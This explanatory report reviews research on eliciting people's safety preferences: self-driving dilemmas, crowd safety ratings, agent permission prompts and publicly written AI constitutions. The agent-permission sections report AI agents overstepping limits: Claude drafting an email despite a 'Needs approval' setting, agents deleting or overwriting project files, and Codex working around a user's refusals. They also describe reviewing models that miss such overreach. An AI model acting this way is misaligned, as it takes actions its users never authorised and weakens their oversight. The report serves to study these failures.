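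Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2017 that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Liu and colleagues reply that cars released so early would still kill many people, and that the public reaction could set the technology back. They also don't propose requiring their own four-to-five-times figure immediately, since that would keep the cars from getting the road experience they need to improve.

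### Choosing victims

The Moral Machine website presented a much rarer situation, in which a self-driving car was about to crash and kill one of two sets of victims. Visitors chose which way the car should go. The scenarios varied nine features, including the victims' number, age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. More than four million people from 233 countries and territories visited between June 2016 and December 2017, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car’s Moral Compass*, an article by one of the site's creators.

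The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People in most countries shared these preferences, but not equally strongly. The preference for sparing the young, for example, was weaker in Eastern countries. A country's rule of law also helped to predict whether people would approve of a car that protected its passengers at the expense of jaywalkers.

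The article recommends that experts use these preferences as one piece of evidence, rather than that programmers or regulators treat them as instructions. It warns that the public can be biased and badly informed, and calls some results troubling, such as a fairly strong preference for saving people of higher status. It considers the data useful mainly because the differences between countries suggest where a universal rule would meet resistance.

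Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision‑making in automated vehicles*, object that forced choices hide people's reasons. Someone may save a child because children can't jump out of the way, or because the child has lived less of her life. Only the first reason also supports protecting a frail old man, so the two lead to different rules for the car. They add that life-or-death dilemmas are exceptions in driving. They asked 100 people, all under 35, which considerations mattered in pairs of critical and ordinary traffic scenes. The importance of physical harm, psychological harm, obeying the law and protecting the car differed significantly between the two kinds of scene, so an engineer can't assume that people's priorities in a crash also apply on a normal journey.

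The website's creators partly answer this by pointing out that a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist has to choose how much room to give each, and that over millions of miles this choice affects who dies. This is a reason to ask people how much room the cyclist should get, but asking them whether a doctor should die instead of an athlete helps little with that decision.

### Judging ordinary driving

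In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Bassam Helou and colleagues asked people about their preferences in ordinary driving. They prepared 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and had people choose the drive they preferred from each pair. They then scored every drive by how badly it broke each of 14 rules that specialists had written. Models that used only these scores predicted people's choices accurately.

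The team also tested a rulebook, a list of rules in order of priority, written independently of the crowd's answers. It performed nearly as well as the trained models and was easier to understand, and the cases where it differed from the crowd's answers suggested improvements and possible new rules. It seems sensible for robots too that specialists propose the rules and ordinary people's choices are used to find the ones that are missing or in the wrong order. But people only compared drives, so their answers cannot show whether either drive in a pair was safe enough.

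Specialists and non-specialists may also differ over which rules a system needs in the first place. Some cars drive themselves only in certain conditions and hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits. Rodak, Pędzierska and colleagues (2020), in *User requirements for autonomous vehicles*, compared what 85 people from the automotive field and 50 visitors to a transport congress in Warsaw wanted from this handover. The two groups gave the same priority to about half of 25 requirements. (The paper counts 13 matches, but its table of answers shows 12.)

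| Requirement | Specialists | Most common answer from visitors |
|---|---|---|
| The driver can take back control at any time | Must | Must (37 of 50) |
| The car checks for drink or drugs before handing over | Should | Must (35 of 50) |
| The controls are easy to understand and use | Should | Must (39 of 50) |
| The system assesses how well the driver took over | Must | Could (19 of 50) |

The visitors ranked six requirements higher than the specialists did and seven lower. Several of those seven concerned training or checking the driver. People who overrate their driving might well see little need for a system that grades it, although the study did not test this explanation.

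The comparison is weak evidence about expertise. The specialists' priorities came from an earlier exercise with a different procedure, and the specialist group included ordinary car drivers. The visitors had chosen to attend a transport congress and may have included transport students. Some verdicts were also very close. One different answer on whether to test drivers on their training would have turned that "must" into a tie.

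### Many ratings of the same answer

Three to five people usually label each chatbot answer for safety. If a quarter of the population would call an answer unsafe, a random group of five will include none of those people 24 per cent of the time.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per conversation. One part has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people in the United States. The other has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. The people who wrote the users' side tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe, but not all succeeded. In an example that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they needn't talk to it if they don't want to.

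In the smaller set, raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question. By this rule, about a third of the verdicts were unsafe, just over 60 per cent were safe and the rest were unsure. These shares depend on the rule as well as the raters, because adding another question could only make the verdicts stricter.

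Trust and safety specialists also judged the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on about 34 per cent of them. In 30 per cent of the conversations, the specialists said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4 per cent. Some raters may have missed a hazard, but the specialists may also have applied a company standard that the public doesn't share, since they belong to the staff who write the rating guidelines.

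### How much groups differ

DIVE, a later collection described in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,000 computer-generated pictures. The raters were 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each person saw about 50 pictures, along with the requests that had produced them, and rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it.

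The table shows how often a rating from the first group was higher than one from the second. A figure of 50 per cent means no difference.

| Groups compared | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Aged 18 to 27, and 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All these differences were statistically significant, even the tiny ones between age groups, because the collection has nearly 32,000 ratings. Even the largest ethnic gap, between Black and White raters, is little help in predicting an individual's ratings. An engineer would get a much more accurate idea of a person's limit by asking than by guessing from their age.

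Small average differences between groups can still change verdicts on particular kinds of content. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5 or 6 per cent) that the remaining reviewers would probably have passed. A company that recruited reviewers from only one group would miss some of these pictures however many reviewers it hired.

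Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had deliberately favoured pictures that earlier reviewers had disagreed about. A random sample would probably produce more agreement, so the figure is not a good estimate of how much people disagree about safety in general.

### Telling disagreement from carelessness

The DICES team removed 19 of the 123 people who rated the smaller set. It looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label or worked suspiciously fast. To check speed, it counted how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of two minutes per conversation. The DIVE team used attention checks and excluded people who did badly on them from its main results.

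Like the removal of inconsistent raters, these filters can exclude lenient people along with careless ones. Someone who thinks words alone can't be unsafe would label every conversation "safe", as would someone who clicks the same button without reading. Filtering out fast raters may also exclude people who simply read quickly.

Agreement within groups can also help show whether disagreement is sincere. If all disagreement came from random carelessness, people would agree with their own group no more than with outsiders. In DIVE, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another nearly 40 per cent more than with everyone else, which suggests a shared view. For women as a whole, the figure was only 4 per cent. But the method can't identify a sincere person whose view is rare in every group. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to separate honest disagreement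 from error; asking some questions twice would help.

DIVE also let people answer "unsure" and explain their ratings, and they wrote 5,372 comments. A household engineer could do the same with little extra effort. If the grandmother marks a trip as unsafe and adds that she can't step aside quickly, the engineer can tell without statistics that she was paying attention.

### When specialists prefer the less safe answer

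Better-qualified raters still need a good question. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries compared medical answers from 13 language models. They chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them, and scored each answer from −2 to 2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

For 5,162 of these choices, the researchers could compare the vote with the same clinician's harmlessness scores. In 4.0 per cent, the clinician chose the answer they had scored as more harmful. In another 42 per cent, they had given both answers the same harmlessness score. The vote therefore carried no positive safety signal in 46.0 per cent of the comparisons.

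The ties make the result less alarming than it first appears. When clinicians gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, they voted for the safer one about 93 per cent of the time. When the scores were equal, they had to choose on some other ground and could reasonably pick the clearer answer. But if an engineer then treated every vote as evidence about safety, the system would learn something else from almost half of them.

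Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. This doesn't show that style mattered more to the clinicians than safety, because the qualities overlap. A complete answer, for example, is often also an accurate one. The most preferred model received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0 per cent of ratings, compared with 7.2 per cent for the runner-up, but the models had not all answered the same questions, so their ranking is also hard to interpret.

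The clinicians were specialists in the subject, so ignorance of medicine can't explain why so many votes lacked a safety signal. They were asked only which answer was better. Safe RLHF uses separate questions about helpfulness and safety to avoid this problem.

### Safe for a particular person

Even a direct question about safety can be impossible to answer without knowing who is at risk. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied health and financial advice from three leading chatbots. They recruited people with professional experience in health care or financial advice to write profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might be in debt, chronically ill and socially isolated.

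The researchers then had the same answers rated for safety from 1 to 7, with and without the user's profile. Without the profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With it, they scored 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable users but only 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable. Rating the answers for an average user therefore overstated their safety for the people most likely to be harmed by them.

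When users' questions included up to five personal facts, the chatbots gave somewhat safer advice. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the ratings made without a profile. Ordinary users seemed to know which facts mattered. Of the five facts they said they would be most likely to mention, an average of 4.5 on health topics and 3.75 on financial topics were also in the professionals' top five.

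The study used another language model as the rater, and the researchers did not check its scores against human experts' scores. A profile full of misfortunes may have led the rater to give lower scores regardless of the advice, so the two-point drop is better evidence that context matters than of how large its effect is.

The same difficulty would arise if a company paid strangers to label recordings of household robots' trips. A stranger who sees a robot pass half a metre from an elderly woman holding a full cup may reasonably call the trip safe, but judging it properly requires knowing that she has a tremor, which her family could easily have mentioned.

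## AI agents in use: the limits people set and the actions they approve

People who let a software agent read their email or spend their money express safety preferences as they use it. When the agent is about to delete a file or buy a ticket, a person or an automated system has to decide whether to allow it, and the decision takes effect at once. These decisions leave records, and researchers have begun to test how well people make them.

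### How a person's limits reach an agent

A person using an AI agent can approve each action as it comes up or set rules in advance, such as "never send anything to a new contact". Alternatively, a second AI model can judge each action for them, based on what they asked the agent to do. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents mostly relied on frequent approval prompts. Where they didn't, they tended to use a reviewing model that users could barely see or control.

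A user may not know which approval method is in use. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set a tool to "Needs approval", yet Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user with that setting would think she was approving every action, even though a model was deciding some of them.

The research proposals were weak in a different way. Only six of the 21 clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

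### Writing rules for an assistant's day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared all three methods in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They spent about 11 minutes supervising a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the person had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the assigned task, such as trying to buy a lounge pass, read private messages or announce the trip publicly.

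One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. Eight ran without a prompt, and participants approved or denied the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions. The model never blocked an action itself. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

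| | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Under all three designs, the assistant completed most of its required actions and people felt similarly in control.

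The low figure has a lot to do with the rules people chose. Unlike the crowdworkers who wrote rules about hints for a children's game, these participants could put off a decision, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules led to 199 prompts about overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran because of an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They wrote their rules before the day began, so they could not have known what "never" would block.

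The higher approval rate among people who had written rules is harder to explain. They didn't see a random selection of prompts, because anyone who chose "never" for a kind of action wasn't asked about it. But even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60 per cent of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40 per cent when people judged every action. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since the model-review group saw about as many prompts and approved fewer. Perhaps people felt that writing rules had already dealt with the danger. The instructions also told the model-review group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, which may have made them more cautious. Yan's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

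Yan assigned the first participants at random, but after exclusions only 16 of 94 were in the standing-rules group, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. The later recruits did not create the result, because the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was even larger among the first 94, at 25.0 points. The small size of the original group is still a concern, because if each design were equally likely, a group of 16 or fewer would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Some people may have quit at the extra step of writing rules. If they were more cautious than those who stayed, the comparison makes standing rules look worse than they are.

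One imaginary day cannot show how people would use rules over months. A real user might change "ask" to "never" after a bad experience, or to "allow" after dozens of prompts. No real money or messages were at risk, so participants may also have been too willing to approve actions.

### When the user says yes

Yan defines overreach by what the task requires, not by what the user wants. Nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, but 98 of the 109 participants who received that prompt allowed it. It seems wrong to count those approvals as failures of protection, since people often want a helper to do slightly more than they asked. The call doesn't explain the difference between the groups, though. With that prompt excluded, people approved 61 per cent of overreach prompts under standing rules and 32 per cent when they judged every action.

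An approval is better evidence of a mistake when it contradicts the person's own earlier answer. Before the simulated day, participants said what the assistant should do in eight short examples, such as buying an optional extra they hadn't requested. People in the standing-rules group later received prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had answered "never" to, and approved 24. Some may have reconsidered when they saw that the extra was travel insurance for $12, while others may have clicked without thinking. At the end, participants marked each completed action as fine, unwanted or uncertain. Yan does not report these answers, which would help show how many approvals people regretted.

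An approved action can still be overreach in Yan's sense, but it is a failure of protection only if the user misunderstood it, wasn't paying attention or had no right to approve it alone. For example, when the assistant reads private messages, the people who wrote them have no say in the user's decision.

### What the prompt leaves out

A user may also approve a harmful action because the approval prompt doesn't show what makes it harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

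In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0 per cent of the forbidden requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5 per cent. The last version contained the same facts as the log but also stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice data. This reduced approvals to 24.2 per cent, though the difference from the log version could be due to chance.

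Better information therefore prevented many wrong approvals, but it roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 seconds with the combined statement. At 33 seconds each, fifty prompts would take nearly half an hour. Half the requests the volunteers saw were forbidden, which probably kept them more alert than someone whose agent rarely does anything wrong.

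### Predicting the answer instead of asking

If people can't answer dozens of prompts well, a program could learn their preferences and answer for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which of their data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

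About 97 per cent of participants shared data at least once that the researchers considered unnecessary (over-permission), and 91 per cent withheld data at least once that the researchers considered necessary (under-permission). Over-permission was much more frequent, and often came from misunderstanding the task. Participants shared unnecessary data 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed it, and 38 per cent of the time when they recognised that it didn't.

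Withholding data is harder to call an error. Participants refused to share their social security number in about 46 per cent of cases, although the researchers had judged it necessary for the task. Some may have understood this and preferred to do without the service. That choice depends on what they are willing to tolerate, so the researchers' list of necessary data cannot show that it was a mistake.

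People's answers were more consistent within some areas than others. About 85 per cent of participants either allowed every request about entertainment or refused them all, and the figure was the same for smart homes. For shopping, finance and travel, it was only 32 to 44 per cent. These figures compare a person's answers to different requests, so they don't measure test-retest stability.

Wu and colleagues then trained a program to predict each person's answers from their earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1 per cent of the time, and 94.4 per cent on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. A program that always shared the data would have been right 69 per cent of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test were "always". The trained program was slightly less accurate than that, at 66.9 per cent, when it had none of a person's earlier answers,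 but its accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent when it had one to four.

The errors were most common where a mistake could be harmful or where a person's answers varied. Accuracy was 59.1 per cent for payment details and 49.0 per cent for one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others. The program would also have shared about 15 per cent of the data that people had said never to share.

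A predicted preference shouldn't count as a stated one. The researchers tested the program only on "always" and "never", which made up about 45 per cent of people's answers. In the rest, people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, so a program that gave a permanent answer for them would override what they had clearly said.

The best argument for prediction is that a good guess may match a user's wishes better than her own click does when she is tired. But she can inspect and withdraw a rule she wrote herself, while a guess may rest partly on strangers' choices. If engineers also train the program on its own guesses, its mistakes will begin to look like her habits. Predictions are too weak a basis for sharing payment details. A sensible compromise would be to use them to suggest answers or decide on low-stakes actions that the user can undo, and to label them as predictions in the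 record.

### A 97 per cent approval rate

The largest records of approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March. Most of these users are developers, who should understand computer commands better than most people, so their results probably overstate how well non-specialists would judge such prompts.

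The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 per cent, and Anthropic says most requests are probably routine. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently reading them, though they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

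Users who approve actions automatically may also be supervising the agent in other ways, which an approval rate does not measure. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports interviews with developers who set limits beforehand, planned work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results.

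Testing whether people read the prompts requires planting a gold question in a realistic setting, in this case a prompt they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

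The later decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed the command, because roughly five in six approved it even early on. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain some of the decline.

The testers were not protecting their own files, so real users may take more care. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made a reviewing model the default in Claude Code. That model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Even so, the test is much better evidence of inattention than the 97 per cent figure, because every tester should have refused the commands.

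It also shows that a system would learn little from a user's approval. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and users approve 98 per cent of harmless commands and 86 per cent of dangerous ones. After an approval, the chance that the command was dangerous falls only from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The user may have clicked "approve" without looking at the command.

### Permissions that outlast the task

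Many developers who face a constant stream of prompts choose "allow", which Yan's participants avoided. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. Of all active users, 62 per cent had at some point turned off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts at most, so they had little reason to want fewer.

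*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Inadequate user review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

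These reports show how approval fails, but not how often, because people rarely complain publicly when a prompt has prevented damage. Users were also rarely the only cause of the failures. The same analysis found mistakes by the AI model in 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software in 218.

A reviewing model spares users the approval prompts, but it still has to determine what they have agreed to. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the reviewing model missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, one user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not clearly give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

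This problem now affects more than programmers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that model review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. A model will therefore infer limits from the requests of people without technical training, even if they have never written a rule.

### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee recalled that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring." Another stopped reviewing an agent's work when a deadline was three hours away.

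Such accounts probably overstate how carefully people check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with an agent, separates how well the programmers think they oversaw the agent, what they did to check its work, and whether they fixed a defect that the researchers had planted. Surveys directly measure only the first of these, whereas Anthropic's test measured whether people caught the danger.

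The practitioners were much firmer about a few severe risks. About 62 per cent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 per cent would never give it full administrative control of a computer. People may therefore find it easier to permanently ban something specific and serious than a broad category such as "delete something", which covers both junk mail and family photographs.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or time pressure, so a system shouldn't treat them as lasting preferences. Yan suggests a safer use for them. If a user keeps approving messages to the same recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient alone and ask the user to confirm it.

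A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee denied several requests while using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a program. Eventually the agent stopped asking and carried on by another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. "No" might have meant "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all". The same problem could arise if a robot's owner refused a route past her child and the robot chose another route just as close to the child. Two buttons, "not this way" and "not near her at all", would let the owner show which she meant.

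## Case reports: public groups that helped to write rules

Users can set limits only for their own agents. Usually a company alone chooses the default settings and any minimum protection that no user may lower. Since 2023, a few organisations have asked members of the public to help by voting on rules, ranking examples or discussing cases in groups.

### A thousand Americans and a chatbot's constitution

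In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a constitution, a written list of principles for training. In this kind of training, a program picks whichever of two answers to the same request better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns to give answers like those picked.

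A survey company recruited people to match the adult population on age, gender, income and region. It accepted only those who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post from October 2023, people in trials without this filter were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues expected little bias from the filter because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most people.

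Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and could add their own after 30 votes. They did not discuss the statements with each other. The organisers cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and ideas that could not be implemented through training.

Software then sorted the voters into two groups by voting pattern, with about 65 per cent in one and 35 per cent in the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second, and the organisers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. If 99 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score only 0.59 and be dropped, even though about 85 per cent of all voters supported it. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supported would score 0.74 and be kept.

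The smaller group therefore has a partial veto. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description seems fair, because the score protects only people who vote alike in large numbers. If people with a hand tremor are scattered across both groups, their objections will barely lower a statement's score.

The organisers chose a cut-off that would give the public's constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, because they knew that training worked with a list of that size. After they merged similar statements, 75 rules remained.

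### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from the company. The model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories of a bias test, a difference Anthropic called "clear but small". The two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge.

The effect on safety is less clear. In their text, Huang and colleagues report that human raters' comparisons of the models' answers put the company's version 22 points ahead on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. They describe this lead as only just significant. But their table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, and Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

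Nobody tested directly how well the model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had yet to study this for any particular principle. Huang and colleagues give examples that fit the rules. The public's model had a rule to choose the "least scary" response and refused to tell a scary story about death, while the company's model told one. But the researchers wrote such requests to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how reliably the rules worked. Both models also trained on the same requests, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some of the public's rules may not have been relevant to those requests.

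About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, but its list had no close match for the company's rules on medical advice and on suitability for children. The organisers had suggested a statement against posing as a professional adviser, but nothing like it appears among the public's 75 rules. Voters may have overlooked the danger or wanted the advice, but the vote didn't record their reasons.

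### From "never" to "least"

One participant's statement was "The AI should never be harmful to anyone." The organisers merged it with an example of their own, that the AI shouldn't harm the user or anyone else, and rewrote the result to suit the training method. The final rule begins "Choose the response that is least harmful" and adds that the response should be the least likely to cause harm.

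A rule worded with "least" compares answers instead of setting a limit, as "never" would, so it can favour an answer that is still unsafe. Two of the 75 rules kept a flat prohibition, for example on showing users how to harm themselves, but the program still had to pick one of the two answers it was given.

People can easily agree on "never harmful" because it leaves open which harms count and how unlikely they have to be, but an engineer has to decide both. Tang, Moffat and colleagues give the example of "do not tailgate" in *Encoding Social & Ethical Values in Autonomous Navigation*. A self-driving car needs this rule expressed as a distance, which engineers calculate from figures such as the average human response time and the hardest braking that is still comfortable.

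A family might similarly agree that its robot shouldn't crowd the child. The robot's stopping distance is

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.5 metres to stop when moving at 0.5 metres per second, and 1.5 metres when moving at 1 metre per second. An engineer can measure all of this, but the extra room needed in case the child runs towards the robot depends partly on the family's tolerance for risk.

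Translating a written rule into formal terms can even reverse it. Tang and colleagues quote a requirement that a care robot call for help when a user has fallen, "regardless of user consent". The formal version beside it makes an exception for users who don't agree to such calls, so a robot that followed it perfectly could fail to get help for someone the written rule was meant to protect.

### OpenAI asks about examples

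OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company sought public views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. They did not read the Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings.

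A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80 per cent of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that the Spec's text matches public opinion. OpenAI had previously trained the model on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's even where the text was vague.

The disagreements centred on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. In the first, a model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals, which a model checked against people's written reasons. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent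 in one conversation.

OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. They considered dangers that a person ranking single answers would have had little reason to consider, such as the use of permissive rules for large-scale political manipulation. The company was less willing to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority, so the public had the least influence on the firmest limits.

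The exercise led to changes in a document. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it announced the edits without measuring whether they changed a model's behaviour.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports another use of the same exercise. Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and written their own. The researchers released about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 requests, and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request.

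To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs, perhaps because averaging partly cancels out individual differences.

The short version is easier to apply, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views. Selecting for agreement tends to remove the conflicts on which a system most needs guidance. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context, but the four criteria in the short version don't mention religion. Similarly, the organisers of the 2023 vote dropped two opposing statements about individual liberty and the common good because neither had enough support in both groups.

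### Making principles conflict

EETAS, a workshop method for autonomous systems, starts from those conflicts. Menon, Carta and Foerster, in *EETAS*, published it in 2022 for use early in a machine's design, when public opinion can still influence it. The workshop has these steps:

1. The developers describe the machine in plain language.
2. Teams receive cards with principles such as "System obeys human commands" and "System promotes human long-term health", and may add or discard some.
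3. Each team invents situations in which two principles conflict. For example, a user might tell the robot not to remind them about today's medicine.
4. Teams swap situations and decide what the robot should do, and under what conditions they would accept something else.

Teams can represent each conflict with a sliding bar in a wooden-block toy, and they write down their conclusions for the designers. The written conditions are probably more useful, because a designer can implement "Obey, if the user has confirmed that she understands the risk" but cannot tell from a bar's position when one principle should take priority.

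Only a pilot with fewer than 20 participants has tested the workshop. Of these, 93 per cent had a background in design and 43 per cent in robotics. They used a fixed set of eight principles to discuss an imaginary home robot, and no developer built a robot from the results. Participants without a robotics background rated their understanding of such conflicts at 2.6 out of 5 before the workshop and 3.8 afterwards. Participants also ranked the principles before and after, but Menon and colleagues do not report the rankings, so readers cannot tell whether the discussion changed their priorities.

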